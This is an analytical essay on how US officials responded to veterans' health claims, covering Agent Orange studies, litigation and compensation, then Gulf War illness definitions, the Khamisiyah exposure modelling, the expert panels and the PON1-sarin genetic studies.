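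The Pentagon suspended the use of Agent Orange in April 1970, within about a year of the mouse results becoming public, and ended all herbicide spraying in 1971. American foresters went on using 2,4,5-T until 1979. If officials had been protecting the herbicide itself, they would probably have kept using it longer. Admitting that a weapon has already injured people can be much harder than giving it up near the end of a war, and the resistance began when veterans asked for compensation.

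In 1977 the wife of Charles Owen, a veteran dying of cancer, contacted Maude DeVictor, a benefits counsellor in the VA's Chicago office. Owen believed Agent Orange had made him ill. He died, and the VA refused his widow's claim. DeVictor telephoned Alvin Young, an Air Force plant scientist, to ask what the military had sprayed, and wrote a memo of what he said. She then began asking the veterans, wives and widows who came to her office about exposure and illness. When the VA found out, it told her to stop and return to her assigned work. She carried on, and in March 1978 a Chicago television station broadcast a documentary that brought the issue to national attention.

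DeVictor's list could not establish a cause, because she had no comparison group and veterans who came to a benefits office were more likely than others to be ill. Her managers could fairly say that research was not her job. But she had found a pattern that needed checking, and they told her to stop without giving the task to anyone else. Congress ordered a study the following year.

### Why the veterans sued the manufacturers

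The veterans could not sue the government because the Feres doctrine bars soldiers from recovering damages from the United States for injuries that arise from military service. So Paul Reutershan, a former helicopter crew chief who had flown through clouds of herbicide, sued Dow, Monsanto and Diamond Shamrock. He died of cancer in December 1978, aged 28. In January 1979 his colleagues and their lawyer filed a class action for all Vietnam veterans and their families.

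The companies replied that they had made what the military ordered. Under the government contractor defence, a company is not liable for a product made to the government's specifications if the government knew at least as much about the danger as the company did. This gave the companies a reason to argue that officials had known a great deal. They also tried to bring the United States into the case, presumably to make it share the cost. Even with the Feres doctrine, government lawyers had reason to be careful about what officials admitted.

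The trial was due to begin on 7 May 1984. The judge, Jack Weinstein, pressed both sides to settle, and on the eve of the trial seven companies agreed to the $180 million fund. It paid totally disabled veterans and the survivors of those who had died, supported social services for others, and set aside money for Australians and New Zealanders. No jury decided whether Agent Orange had made anyone ill. Weinstein wrote that a causal connection might one day be proved, but that the veterans had not produced enough evidence to put before a jury.

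Some veterans had left the class to sue separately. In 1987 an appeals court rejected their claims, ruling that the government had known as much about the hazards as the companies had. Veterans could not win against the companies, which had been working for the government, or sue the government itself, because they had been soldiers. Their only remaining route to compensation was the VA, which wanted proof that the herbicide had caused their diseases, so the official research became very important.

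### The men who flew the planes

The Air Force began its study in 1979 and first examined the men in 1982. It compared about 1,200 Ranch Hand veterans with airmen who had flown similar planes in the region without handling herbicides. The men had week-long examinations, usually every five years until 2002, by doctors who did not know which group each man was in. Gough, who had overseen the government's Agent Orange research for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, defends the study in *The Political Science of Agent Orange and Dioxin*. The Ranch Hand veterans were certainly exposed. MMWR (1988), the CDC's weekly bulletin, reported that 147 of them still averaged 49 parts per trillion of TCDD in their blood fat, and that 62% had more than 20, the usual upper limit for Americans with no known exposure.

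But 1,200 men are too few to study a rare disease. If a cancer normally strikes one man in 1,000 over the period of the study, about one of the 1,200 will get it even without the herbicide. If the herbicide doubles the risk, two or three will, and nobody could tell that increase from chance. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences warned the Air Force of this in 1980. It added that the public would not trust a study of Air Force spraying run by the Air Force.

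The panel was right about trust. *Fatal Flaws* (1998), a six-month investigation by The San Diego Union-Tribune, concluded that the $200 million study might be useless. It found that officials had withheld two reports of serious birth defects among the veterans' children for years, while other veterans were starting families. It also reported that the VA had relied heavily on the study to deny compensation. A small study that finds no harm is weak evidence of safety, but an agency that does not want to pay can still use it to reject claims.

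In 1997 the Air Force researchers did report one harm, a link between dioxin and adult-onset diabetes. Gough thinks even this was a mistake, made because they were under great political pressure to find something. By then government scientists were under pressure both to find harm and to find none.

### The study that the government cancelled

In 1979 Congress ordered the VA to study veterans exposed to Agent Orange. The VA hired the University of California, Los Angeles, to design the study, but the Office of Technology Assessment rejected the design. In January 1983 the VA handed the study to the CDC, where Vernon Houk, the head of environmental health, took charge of it.

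The CDC first compared men who had served in Vietnam with men who had served elsewhere. According to Gough, it found no health problems that doctors had not seen in veterans of other wars. Such a comparison can easily miss the effect of a herbicide. If one man in twenty was heavily exposed and his risk of a disease doubled, the disease would be only 5% more common among Vietnam veterans as a whole.

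A second project, the Agent Orange Study, was meant to solve this problem by comparing exposed and unexposed men who had all served in Vietnam. For each day of a man's tour, researchers would compare the position of his company (about 200 men) with the places where planes had recently sprayed. A company that came within two kilometres of fresh spray counted as possibly exposed. The CDC expected to sort the men into low, medium and high exposure groups, but in early trials almost nobody fell into the medium or high groups.

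The CDC then argued that the records were too poor to use. According to Time's *A Cover-Up on Agent Orange?* (1990), the Pentagon's records group repeatedly replied that daily journals and situation reports could fill the gaps. Houk's team did not use them, objecting that a company might be spread across 300 yards or 12 miles. John Murray, a retired general, spent four months reviewing the records for the defence secretary. He thought they were useful but did not feel able to argue with scientists, and in May 1986 he suggested cancelling the study.

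This dispute does not fit a simple version of the self-protection view. The Pentagon had done the spraying, yet its staff said its records were good enough. The CDC, which would not have paid any of the compensation, said they were not. If fear of liability had decided each agency's position, we would expect each to have taken the other's side.

The CDC's handling of criticism is harder to defend. Consultants for the Institute of Medicine reported that the Pentagon group could locate the troops and fill the gaps, and that the CDC had left out many of the men most likely to have been exposed. Time found that the CDC never passed this report to the White House. Murray learned of it much later and began to doubt his own advice.

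### The blood test

The White House panel agreed to let Houk try another method before it gave up. TCDD leaves the body so slowly that a blood test can detect heavy exposure decades later. If men with high exposure scores had more TCDD in their blood, the records would be useful after all. *Serum 2,3,7,8-Tetrachlorodibenzo-p-dioxin Levels* (DeStefano, Devine, Flanders and colleagues, 1988) reported the CDC's results. The CDC tested 646 soldiers who had served in the most heavily sprayed region in 1967 and 1968, and 97 who had never been to Vietnam.

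Both groups averaged about 4 parts per trillion. Neither the five exposure scores based on military records nor a man's own account of his exposure predicted his level. Only two of the 646 had more than 20 parts per trillion, and both said their health was excellent. The CDC concluded that most ground troops who had not handled herbicides had not been heavily exposed. The government had cancelled the Agent Orange Study in September 1987 based on the early results, after spending $43 million.

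Critics said that the test came 20 years too late. DeStefano and colleagues had an answer, which depends on how fast the body removes TCDD. They assumed that everyone has a background level of 4 parts per trillion and that anything above it halves every seven years. A man who had *C* parts per trillion in Vietnam would, after *t* years, have

4 + (*C* − 4) × ½^(*t*/7).

Someone who came home with 33 parts per trillion would still have about 8 after 20 years. The researchers calculated that if at least a quarter of the men had once had more than about 30, the average at the time of the study would have been 1 to 2 parts per trillion higher, and that their study had a 99% chance of detecting such a difference. The high levels among the Ranch Hand men also support the CDC, because those men had been exposed just as long ago.

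The same formula shows that the study could have missed some high exposures. To have more than 20 parts per trillion after 20 years, a man must have started with about 120. If only one soldier in twenty had come home with 33 parts per trillion, the average would have risen by 0.2, too little for a study of this size to detect. The sample was also narrow. More than 94% of the Vietnam veterans came from five battalions, and the researchers excluded men who had died and did not test the Army Chemical Corps, whose men had handled the herbicides. The results are good evidence that most infantrymen received a low dose, but they do little to rule out a high dose in a sizeable group.

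Kang, Dalager and colleagues (2006) later studied that missing group in *Health Status of Army Chemical Corps Vietnam Veterans Who Sprayed Defoliant*. They surveyed 1,499 Chemical Corps veterans who had served in Vietnam and 1,428 who had served elsewhere, and measured TCDD in the blood of 897. Men who had sprayed herbicides reported more diabetes, heart disease and high blood pressure. The paper appeared 19 years after the government had cancelled its main study for lack of enough exposed soldiers.

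### The charge of a cover-up

Weeks before the cancellation, an Institute of Medicine committee reviewed the blood study and urged the CDC to delete each of its main conclusions because the evidence did not support them. The CDC did have serious scientific support, since two other bodies, the working group and the Office of Technology Assessment, judged the study scientifically valid. But Time reported that the White House never received the committee's review either, so the officials who made the decision did not hear from the CDC's strongest critics.

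In August 1990 the House Committee on Government Operations published *The Agent Orange coverup*, whose subtitle called the affair "a case of flawed science and political manipulation". According to the Bangor Daily News, the committee charged that the Reagan administration had obstructed the study. Some committee members dissented. *The Story of Agent Orange*, a veterans' account, says many veterans suspected that the motive was to avoid hundreds of millions of dollars in health care and disability claims. Houk replied that he had opposed the study on strictly scientific grounds and would have gone ahead had he found enough exposed men.

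Elmo Zumwalt made the harshest accusations. As the Navy's commander in Vietnam, he had ordered spraying in the Mekong Delta. His son served there on river patrols and died of lymphoma in 1988. The next year, the secretary of veterans affairs asked Zumwalt to judge whether it was at least as likely as not that particular diseases were statistically associated with Agent Orange. In *Report to Secretary of the Department of Veterans Affairs*, Zumwalt (1990) linked a long list of diseases to the herbicide and found that the VA's advisory committee had not been impartial. He told Congress that the CDC's work was a fraud. Zumwalt was a grieving father and not a scientist, so his list of diseases deserves less weight than his criticism of how the VA reached its decisions.

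The record shows that officials withheld criticism and that the administration wanted the matter closed. Papers of the Department of Health and Human Services (1988) from that December state that no major health effects could yet be associated with Agent Orange in Vietnam, and recommend publishing the last two studies and then shutting down the working group. By then Houk, who had run the disputed study, chaired the working group's science panel, whose scientists advised the White House on the study.

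There is much less evidence that anyone falsified results to save money. One CDC finding even cost the government money. In 1990, the agency's study of rare cancers reported that Vietnam veterans had about a 50% higher risk of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and the VA began compensating veterans who had the disease. The study did not find that Agent Orange explained the higher risk.

### Rebuilding the flight records

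Before the cancellation, independent researchers had offered a way to measure exposure. Stellman and Stellman (1986), in *Estimation of Exposure to Agent Orange and Other Defoliants Among American Troops*, used the military's file of spray missions to calculate how likely a soldier was to have been exposed. On the Institute of Medicine's advice, the government later paid for a fuller reconstruction, which appeared in 2003.

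Stellman and colleagues corrected the file mission by mission and compared it with papers in the National Archives. They found folders for about half of the Air Force's spraying projects, which included some 200 missions from before August 1965 that were missing from the file. The new total was more than seven million litres above an official 1974 estimate. Many of the added missions had sprayed Agent Purple, an earlier mixture with far more dioxin. The 1974 study had estimated that 106 to 163 kilograms of the dioxin TCDD were sprayed on Vietnam. The new estimate was 366 kilograms, and the researchers thought even that could be low.

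Stellman and colleagues also traced how a guess came to be treated as an official fact. Air Force scientists had tested 200 drums from a stockpile of about 26,000 and found very high dioxin levels in four. An Air Force report argued that these four must have contained Agent Purple, because an officer remembered that as many as 20 drums of it might have been in the stockpile. Stellman and colleagues calculated that the odds of a random sample including four of those 20 drums were about 1 in 76,000. The report's senior author was Alvin Young, the scientist whom DeVictor had telephoned. By 1988 he had dropped the "may" and stated that the four drums were Agent Purple, and the Institute of Medicine later relied on him. The error made Agent Orange look cleaner than it probably was. Young may have sincerely believed what he wrote, but an outsider would have been more likely to check it.

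The reconstruction supports the Pentagon staff who had said their records were usable. A flight path shows only that a man could have been sprayed, and jungle leaves may have caught most of what fell, so the reconstruction does not refute the blood test. But it could have helped researchers find the men most worth testing. In 2003, Stellman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done a large epidemiological study of herbicides and health in either the veterans or the Vietnamese.

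### Paying without proof

In 1981 Congress had already given Vietnam veterans medical care for illnesses that Agent Orange might have caused, without requiring proof of a link. A 1984 law added temporary benefits for chloracne and a rare skin and liver disorder, but only if the disease had appeared within a year of service. Few veterans with cancer could benefit, because cancers usually take much longer to develop.

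The Agent Orange Act of 1991 went much further by presuming that a list of diseases were connected to service. Anyone who had served in Vietnam between 1962 and 1975 counted as exposed, so a claim no longer depended on where a veteran's company had camped, which the CDC had been unable to determine.

To join the list, a disease must have a "positive association" with exposure, which means that the credible evidence for a link at least equals the credible evidence against it. Suppose four good studies find more of a disease in exposed people and four equally good ones do not. A scientist would call the question open, but under the Act the veteran wins. The Act also took the scientific reviews away from the VA's own committee, though the VA still made the final decision.

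Gough considers the Act a political decision presented as science. The House passed it 412 to 0 and the Senate 99 to 0, and he writes that benefit decisions have since been made as if the CDC and Air Force studies did not exist. Australia's Royal Commission had also cleared the herbicide in 1985. Gough would have preferred Congress to pay the veterans openly out of compassion. His argument is a problem for the self-protection view, since politicians can gain by paying people who deserve sympathy, just as a department can save money by refusing them. But the votes came late, when the veterans were well organized and the public felt guilty about them. For much of the time before that, the officials handling claims had more to lose by paying than by waiting.

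The number of people who benefited was small at first. In September 1992 the department was paying 76 veterans for chloracne, 339 for soft tissue sarcoma and 695 for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. It grew as the list did:

| Year | Main diseases added | Who added them |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Chloracne, non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, soft tissue sarcoma | Congress |
| 1994–1996 | Hodgkin's disease, lung and other respiratory cancers, multiple myeloma, prostate cancer | The department |
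| 2001 | Type 2 diabetes | The department |
| 2010 | Ischaemic heart disease, Parkinson's disease | The department |
| 2021 | Bladder cancer, hypothyroidism, Parkinson's-like symptoms | Congress |
| 2022 | Hypertension and a blood disorder that can precede cancer | Congress |

### The price of a common disease

The last two rows are some of the best evidence for the self-protection view, because by then the law had set a standard of proof and an outside body had reviewed the science. Military Times' *White House responsible for delayed decision on new Agent Orange diseases* (2019) used internal documents that a veteran had obtained to show that the secretary of veterans affairs, David Shulkin, had decided by October 2017 to add the three diseases that joined the list in 2021. White House officials challenged his authority and delayed the decision.

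Hypertension, or high blood pressure, took longer. According to KFF Health News' *Research Linking Agent Orange, Hypertension May Finally Pressure VA To Act* (2016), the department was reluctant to accept the link to Agent Orange because of the cost. In 2018 the National Academies placed hypertension in their highest category of evidence, but the department still did not add it to the list. In *Statement of Shane L. Liermann* (2022), Liermann told a Senate committee about Theodore Kalagian, a Vietnam veteran. The department had refused Kalagian's claim for hypertension, and it had refused his claims for bladder cancer in 2007 and 2017 because that disease was not on the list.

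Compensating veterans for hypertension is expensive because so many older people have it anyway. Suppose, hypothetically, that 600 of every 1,000 elderly veterans would have had it without going to Vietnam, and that the herbicide caused 60 more cases. Nobody can identify the 60, so a presumption covers all 660, and the government makes eleven awards for each case the herbicide caused. The Act made the strength of the evidence the test, so officials who delayed a decision because of its cost were applying a different test. An honest official who accepted the science might still hesitate to make so many awards.

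Congress added hypertension in the PACT Act of 2022, which also covers veterans who breathed smoke from burning waste in Iraq and Afghanistan. DAV and MOAA cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the law will cost at least $278.5 billion over ten years. They say the cost was one of the main reasons the department and the White House budget office resisted it. Both organizations represent veterans who stand to gain, and only part of the money is for Agent Orange. Still, the estimate is several hundred times the manufacturers' 1984 settlement after adjusting for inflation, which gives an idea of how strong the incentive to delay can be.

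### The people under the spray

The Vietnamese were exposed to far more herbicide than most American soldiers and have received much less help. Stellman and colleagues matched the flight paths to a wartime census of villages and found that planes had sprayed directly over 3,181 hamlets with known populations, where at least 2.1 million and perhaps as many as 4.8 million people would have been present. The planes sprayed another 1,430 hamlets whose populations nobody recorded. People were also exposed through used herbicide drums, which merchants near the air bases bought with about two litres still inside each. The residue killed trees and gardens in several towns.

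The number of people who became ill is unknown. A wartime study of 22 hospitals found no rise in stillbirths or birth defects as spraying increased, but its records later proved unreliable. American scientists who visited in 1970 documented reports of both stillbirths and birth defects. The Vietnamese Red Cross said in 2003 that more than a million people were still suffering ill effects, according to AFP's *Amounts of pesticides used in Vietnam war underestimated* (2003). Without a comparison with unsprayed districts, nobody can tell how many of those people would have been ill anyway. When Congress decided to pay American veterans, it was also impossible to tell, for most of them, whether they would have been ill anyway.

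Vietnamese victims sued the manufacturers in 2004. Weinstein dismissed the case in 2005, ruling that the spraying had not broken the international law of its time, and higher courts let the decision stand. The United States has since paid to remove dioxin from former air bases and has funded services for disabled people in sprayed provinces, without accepting that the herbicide caused their disabilities. It presumes that Agent Orange harmed an American veteran who spent one day in Vietnam and later develops diabetes, but not a Vietnamese farmer with the same disease who lived under the flight paths for years. There is no scientific reason for that difference, but the Americans could vote, testify before Congress and embarrass the officials who refused them.

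## Gulf War illness and the view that the evidence was hard to read

Officials can also be slow to accept a harm because nobody can yet tell what made people ill. When the symptoms are common, there are many possible causes and no test identifies the disease, honest investigators may work for years and still disagree. This can happen even if officials neither feel contempt for the sufferers nor fear the cost. Gulf War illness is the case that best fits this explanation.

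An estimated 175,000 to 250,000 of the nearly 700,000 American troops in the war became ill. They reported different combinations of fatigue, headaches, aching joints, poor memory, diarrhoea and rashes. Unlike a lymphoma, which a pathologist can see under a microscope, their illness did not show up on the usual laboratory tests.

### Ordinary symptoms and overlapping exposures

Many veterans who did not deploy to the Gulf have the same symptoms as those who did. *Observational and genetically-informed characterization of Gulf War Illness symptoms* (He, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 34,179 veterans who were in the military during the war. Of those who had deployed to the Gulf, 86% had joint pain, compared with 79% of those who had not. The veterans were about 61 on average when surveyed, so age accounts for many of the aches. The groups differed more in age of onset. Depending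 on the symptom, the median was 38 to 46 among those who had deployed and 45 to 54 among the rest. A doctor treating one tired 30-year-old in 1992 could not have seen this difference in onset.

The suspected causes were also hard to separate, because several of them act on the same enzyme. Nerves make muscles contract by releasing acetylcholine, which the enzyme then clears away. Sarin disables the enzyme, so muscles twitch, the nose and mouth run, and a large dose stops breathing. The army's anti-nerve-agent pills, pyridostigmine bromide, tie up some of the enzyme for a few hours to keep the nerve agent from reaching it. Some of the pesticides that troops used also attack it.

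Angela Menard, a 20-year-old army medic, took the pills because someone stood in front of her until she swallowed them. After a couple of days her muscles twitched, her stomach hurt and she began to drool. She told The War Horse that these were the symptoms she had learned to expect from nerve agent. She had also used pesticides, lived within sight of the burning oil wells, and served in the area that a plume of sarin may have crossed, so even a perfect description of her symptoms would not have identified the cause.

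About half of the troops are thought to have taken the pills. Those in forward positions took the most and were also nearer the oil fires, so the effects of the pills and the smoke are severely confounded. Suppose that the pills double a soldier's risk of illness from 20% to 40%, and that oil smoke is harmless. Suppose also that 400 of 500 men who took the pills breathed smoke, but only 100 of 500 who did not take them did. Then 180 of the 500 men who breathed smoke would be sick (36%), compared with 120 of the 500 who did not (24%). Smoke would appear to raise the risk by half. This apparent effect disappears if researchers compare pill-takers only with other pill-takers, but to do that they must know who took the pills.

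Many early studies skipped this step. The Research Advisory Committee on Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses, in *Gulf War Illness and the Health of Gulf War Veterans* (2008), found that these studies made nearly every wartime exposure look like a cause. A reader who saw vaccines, paint, sand and smoke all apparently causing the same illness could reasonably conclude that sick veterans were blaming every exposure they remembered.

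### Two definitions of the illness

Researchers also had to decide who was ill. The CDC published a definition in 1998, based on a study of Air Force units. It requires symptoms lasting at least six months in two of three groups: fatigue, problems of mood or thinking, and pain in muscles or joints. The survey in *Prevalence and Patterns of Gulf War Illness in Kansas Veterans* (Steele, 2000) used a stricter rule, which required symptoms in three of six groups, adding digestion, breathing and skin. The Kansas definition also excludes anyone with certain conditions that might explain the symptoms, such as cancer, diabetes or heart disease.

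*Gulf War Illness in the 1991 Gulf War and Gulf Era Veteran Population*, by Dursa, Barth and colleagues, applied versions of both rules to the same national survey, which the Department of Veterans Affairs began in 1995. The Advisory Committee collected the results of other surveys.

| Survey | Definition | Ill, deployed | Ill, not deployed | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas, 1998 | Kansas | 34% | 8% | 26 |
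| Kansas, 1998 | CDC | 47% | 20% | 27 |
| National, 1995–1997 | Kansas, modified | 40.6% | 17.2% | 23 |
| National, 1995–1997 | CDC, modified | 50.6% | 17.2% | 33 |
| National, 1999–2001 | CDC, modified | 29% | 16% | 13 |

In the Kansas survey, the two definitions gave almost the same excess but very different relative risks, about 4 and 2.4. In the 1995 survey, the choice of definition changed the excess by ten points. One reason is that 15.8% of the deployed veterans had a condition on the exclusion list, compared with only 8.2% of the others. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 deployed veterans have the symptoms and 200 of 1,000 others do, an excess of 30 points. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second also have an excluded condition, removing them leaves 420 cases and 180, and the excess falls to 24 points. Removing them is correct if diabetes or heart disease caused their symptoms, but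 if the war caused both the condition and the symptoms, it leaves out some of the people the war harmed.

The lowest figure in the table, 13 points, probably also reflects how researchers worded the definition. The Advisory Committee noted that the researchers' changes to the wording had roughly halved the number of veterans who counted as fatigued. A later survey of a larger sample from the same population found an excess of 25 points.

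These choices explain why experts could not agree on how many veterans were ill, but not why anyone doubted that there was an illness, because every version of the definition shows a large excess of illness among those who deployed. Dursa and colleagues used only questionnaires that the department had collected by 1997. In *Gulf War and Health* (2000), the Institute of Medicine accepted that large controlled studies in the United States, Britain and Canada had confirmed the excess of symptoms. The evidence about the cause was much harder to read.

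### Khamisiyah

On 4 March 1991, just after the ground war, American soldiers blew up 37 ammunition bunkers at the Khamisiyah depot, one of which held rockets filled with nerve agent. A few days later they destroyed more of these rockets in an open area known as the pit. Ron Brown, whose unit of the 82nd Airborne Division was at the depot, did not know what the rockets contained. He told The War Horse that within 15 minutes of the first explosions he was sweating heavily, his nose was running and he had a violent headache.

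In November of that year, the Pentagon learned that United Nations inspectors had found chemical weapons at the depot, but it continued to tell veterans and Congress that it had no credible evidence of exposure. In 1994 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, agreed that there was none. Officials did not publicly confirm the demolition until June 1996, and even then they thought it had affected only a few hundred soldiers.

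By that autumn the Pentagon had raised the number to 5,000 troops and then to more than 20,000 by drawing wider circles around the depot. The figure of 98,910 it announced in July 1997 came from computer models of the plume. These models start with an estimate of how much agent escaped, use weather data to calculate where the wind carried it, and compare the plume with the positions of military units.

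Every step of the plume modelling was uncertain. Few weather stations were working in southern Iraq, and no one had counted the rockets or measured what came out of them. If the modelled wind direction is wrong by 10 degrees, the centre of the plume will be about 18 kilometres out of place at a distance of 100 kilometres. That is enough to miss whole units and to include others that were never near the plume.

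The Pentagon ran improved models in 2000 and again estimated that about 100,000 troops had been exposed, but the new list dropped about a third of the people on the 1997 list and added a similar number. Tens of thousands of veterans had therefore received a letter about an exposure that, according to the new models, they had not had. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the modelling was too weak to support the Pentagon's statements about who had been exposed.

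Officials then disagreed about how to describe the result. A 2002 Pentagon report used the words "likely exposed", but 2005 letters to veterans who had taken part in the demolition said they "may have been exposed". According to *Veterans Earn Key Victory in Battle Over Gulf War Illness* (2026), on Military.com, the department acknowledged the discrepancy after a December 2025 meeting with Vietnam Veterans of America and promised to correct its website.

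### How much of the uncertainty was avoidable

Some of the evidence investigators needed was missing. The Advisory Committee found that the army's detectors could barely register nerve agent at levels too low to cause immediate symptoms. No measurement exists of what Ron Brown breathed, because nobody had an instrument that could have made one. The enzyme that sarin disables also recovers within months, so a blood test for the enzyme would have been useless by the time most veterans reported their illness. Investigators of Agent Orange had an advantage here, because its dioxin stays in the body for decades.

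The military could, however, have recorded who took the pills, how many, who received which vaccines, and which pesticides each unit used. It kept no reliable individual records, so researchers have had to rely on veterans' memories. During the war, a colonel whose account the Advisory Committee later printed asked whether the chemical alarms he kept hearing had detected chemicals, and someone told him that they had malfunctioned. That may have been true, but a log of each alarm and what officers did to check it would have been very useful later. The headquarters in charge of the war did keep a chemical log, but in 1997 the Pentagon admitted that it could find only 36 of an estimated 200 pages.

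Officials also withheld information. The CIA acknowledged in 1997 that it had held intelligence since the 1980s linking Khamisiyah to chemical weapons, and had not adequately warned the troops who blew up the depot. A public admission in November 1991 would have let researchers interview the units around the depot within a year, before the soldiers dispersed and years of news coverage shaped their memories, though it would not have provided measured doses. Because of the five-year silence, the experts who reviewed the illness in 1994 assumed that no nerve agent had reached the troops.

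Some of the records are still not public. Veterans' advocates told The War Horse that the Trump administration has promised to release about 37,000 more documents on the Gulf War. The advocates do not know what is in them, and the government has not committed to a date. The Pentagon has said it is looking for more classified papers about Khamisiyah but cannot promise to declassify them.

The view that the evidence was hard to read is correct about the nerve agent dose but only partly correct about everything else. For the pills, vaccines and pesticides, the same institution that failed to collect the evidence later found it inconclusive. That failure may have been ordinary wartime carelessness, since nobody in 1990 expected to need a record of each soldier's pills for a health study. But the army had already faced the same problem with Agent Orange.

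### What the expert panels counted as evidence

The first panels had very little data on sick veterans, and most of it came from people who had volunteered for a medical examination, with no comparison group. A presidential advisory committee, which finished its main report at the end of 1996, reviewed the suspected exposures one at a time and found that none was known to cause lasting illness at the doses troops had probably received. It concluded that stress was probably an important contributing factor.

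The panel reasoned by elimination. Its reasoning had some support, because doctors knew that stress can produce physical symptoms and that soldiers had come home from earlier wars with similar complaints. But the panel held the possible causes to different standards. It ruled out chemicals for lack of studies showing harm at low doses, when hardly anyone had studied low doses. It did not require a study showing that the most stressed Gulf veterans were the ones who became ill. Steele (2008), presenting the Advisory Committee's report, said that arguments about the cause had rested largely on conjecture on all sides.

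The Institute of Medicine used a more formal method. For each substance, its committee asked whether studies of people, including workers, patients and victims of terrorist attacks, showed an association with lasting illness. Animal experiments could make a link more plausible but could not establish one. In 2000 the committee found suggestive evidence that sarin has long-term effects on people exposed to enough of it to fall ill immediately. For doses too low to cause immediate symptoms, it found the evidence insufficient to decide either way. This was a fair summary of the limited research, but "insufficient evidence" is easy to misread as "no effect", and a department that has to decide claims may find it convenient to read it that way.

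The Advisory Committee, which Congress ordered in 1998 and the government appointed in 2002, set out to explain one illness. For each suspected cause, it considered together how many troops were exposed and where, how the exposure affects people and animals in general, and whether it was associated with the illness among Gulf veterans after researchers adjusted for other exposures. By 2008 it also had hundreds of studies that the earlier panels lacked.

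Its case against stress was strong. Studies found post-traumatic stress disorder in 3% to 6% of Gulf veterans, a lower rate than after other wars, and most veterans with Gulf War illness had no psychiatric disorder. Combat raised the risk of post-traumatic stress but, after adjustment, not of Gulf War illness. Troops in Bosnia, Iraq and Afghanistan had also served under stress, for much longer in Iraq and Afghanistan, but no comparable unexplained illness had spread among them. The same comparison counts against depleted uranium as a cause, because American forces used it again in later wars.

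The committee concluded that the pills and the pesticides had caused the illness. In study after study, both remained associated with it after adjustment, and heavier use went with more illness. The committee could not rule out nerve agent, smoke from nearby oil fires, large numbers of vaccines, or combinations of exposures.

This conclusion about pills and pesticides is less secure than the rejection of stress as a cause, because the evidence for it still came largely from veterans' own reports. If ill veterans overstate how long they took the pills, they create a false relation between dose and illness that adjusting for other exposures will not remove. Recall bias does not obviously explain why pills and pesticides stood out from a dozen other things veterans worried about, some of which had more publicity, but veterans may remember swallowing a pill better than breathing dust.

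The committee's members also had commitments of their own. One member, Steele, had devised the Kansas definition, and another, Anthony Hardie, was an ill veteran who had campaigned on the subject since 1995. Members were required by their charter to judge research by whether it improved the health of sick veterans. These commitments don't make their reading of the studies wrong, but they are a reason to compare it with other people's. In 2010 the Institute of Medicine partly agreed with the committee. It accepted that service in the Gulf was associated with multisymptom illness and that no known psychiatric disorder could reliably explain the illness, but it did not name a chemical cause.

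The strongest support for the view that the evidence was hard to read came from the same institution in 2016. Another of its committees advised against further studies trying to link particular exposures to veterans' illnesses unless researchers had reliable information on what each veteran had been exposed to. On this view, the question could no longer be answered. Hardie had argued for years that the department spent too much on counting sick veterans, but he wanted researchers to look harder for what those veterans had in common.

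### A gene and an alarm

A genetic study offered a way around the missing records. In *Evaluation of a Gene–Environment Interaction of PON1 and Low-Level Nerve Agent Exposure*, Haley and colleagues (2022) tested the PON1 gene in 508 ill and 508 healthy veterans from a national survey of 8,020. The gene carries instructions for an enzyme that breaks down certain poisons, and it comes in two versions, Q and R. The Q enzyme is good at destroying sarin, while the R enzyme is poor at it but better against some pesticides. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so a person is QQ, QR or RR.

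The researchers measured exposure by whether veterans reported in a survey that they had heard nerve-agent alarms. For each type, they then divided the odds of illness among veterans who had heard alarms by the odds among those who had not. This odds ratio was 3.75 for QQ veterans, 4.43 for QR and 8.91 for RR. Hearing alarms was associated with illness in all three types, most strongly in RR veterans, whose bodies were worst at destroying sarin.

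Recall bias could not easily produce that pattern, in which the association is more than twice as strong in one genetic type as in another. Suppose that hearing an alarm had no connection to illness and that half of all veterans heard one. If sick veterans over-report, so that 70 of every 100 report an alarm compared with 50 of every 100 healthy veterans, the odds ratio is (70/30) ÷ (50/50), or about 2.3. But veterans did not know their PON1 type when they answered the survey, so those of every type should over-report to the same degree, and the ratio should be about 2.3 in all three groups.

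The researchers measured the combined effect by asking how far it exceeded the sum of the separate ones. If OR₁₁ is the odds ratio for RR veterans who heard alarms, OR₁₀ for RR veterans who did not, and OR₀₁ for QQ veterans who did, all compared with QQ veterans who heard none, the excess is

OR₁₁ − OR₁₀ − OR₀₁ + 1.

If the gene alone gave 1.5, the alarms alone 4 and the two together 4.5, the excess would be zero, because each would have added only its own share. Haley and colleagues found an excess of 7.69, with a confidence interval from 2.71 to 19.13. The interval is wide but lies well above zero. Haley's university, UT Southwestern, announced in a press release, *UTSW genetic study confirms sarin nerve gas as cause of Gulf War illness* (2022), that the researchers had solved the mystery.

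The geneticist David Curtis objected that the sick and healthy veterans in the study had not been matched by ancestry. The R version of the PON1 gene makes up about 29% of copies in people of European descent and 65% in people of African descent. It made up 47% of copies in the sick group and 33% in the healthy group, and a difference of that kind would appear if more of the sick veterans were Black, regardless of sarin's effect. Haley and two colleagues answered that they had included race in an early version of the analysis and it had made almost no difference. Marc Weisskopf, an epidemiologist who had written a commentary on the study, added that unequal ancestry would distort the apparent effect of the gene alone, but not the interaction between the gene and hearing alarms. He also noted that PON1 type did not predict which healthy veterans had heard alarms.

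These replies answer most of the objection. Ancestry could still mislead if alarms were more strongly associated with illness among Black veterans for another reason, such as where they served. The best check is to repeat the analysis within one ancestry group. *Genomic interplay between deployment exposures and Gulf War illness in Million Veteran Program participants* (Qiu, Cabrera-Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) did so with 6,882 veterans of European descent. Each R copy multiplied the odds ratio for reported exposure to chemical or biological agents by about 1.4. If there were no interaction, the chance of a result that large would be 1.2%. That is far short of the standard for a genome-wide search, but it is respectable for a gene that earlier work had singled out. The result supports the 2022 finding, though the effect is smaller.

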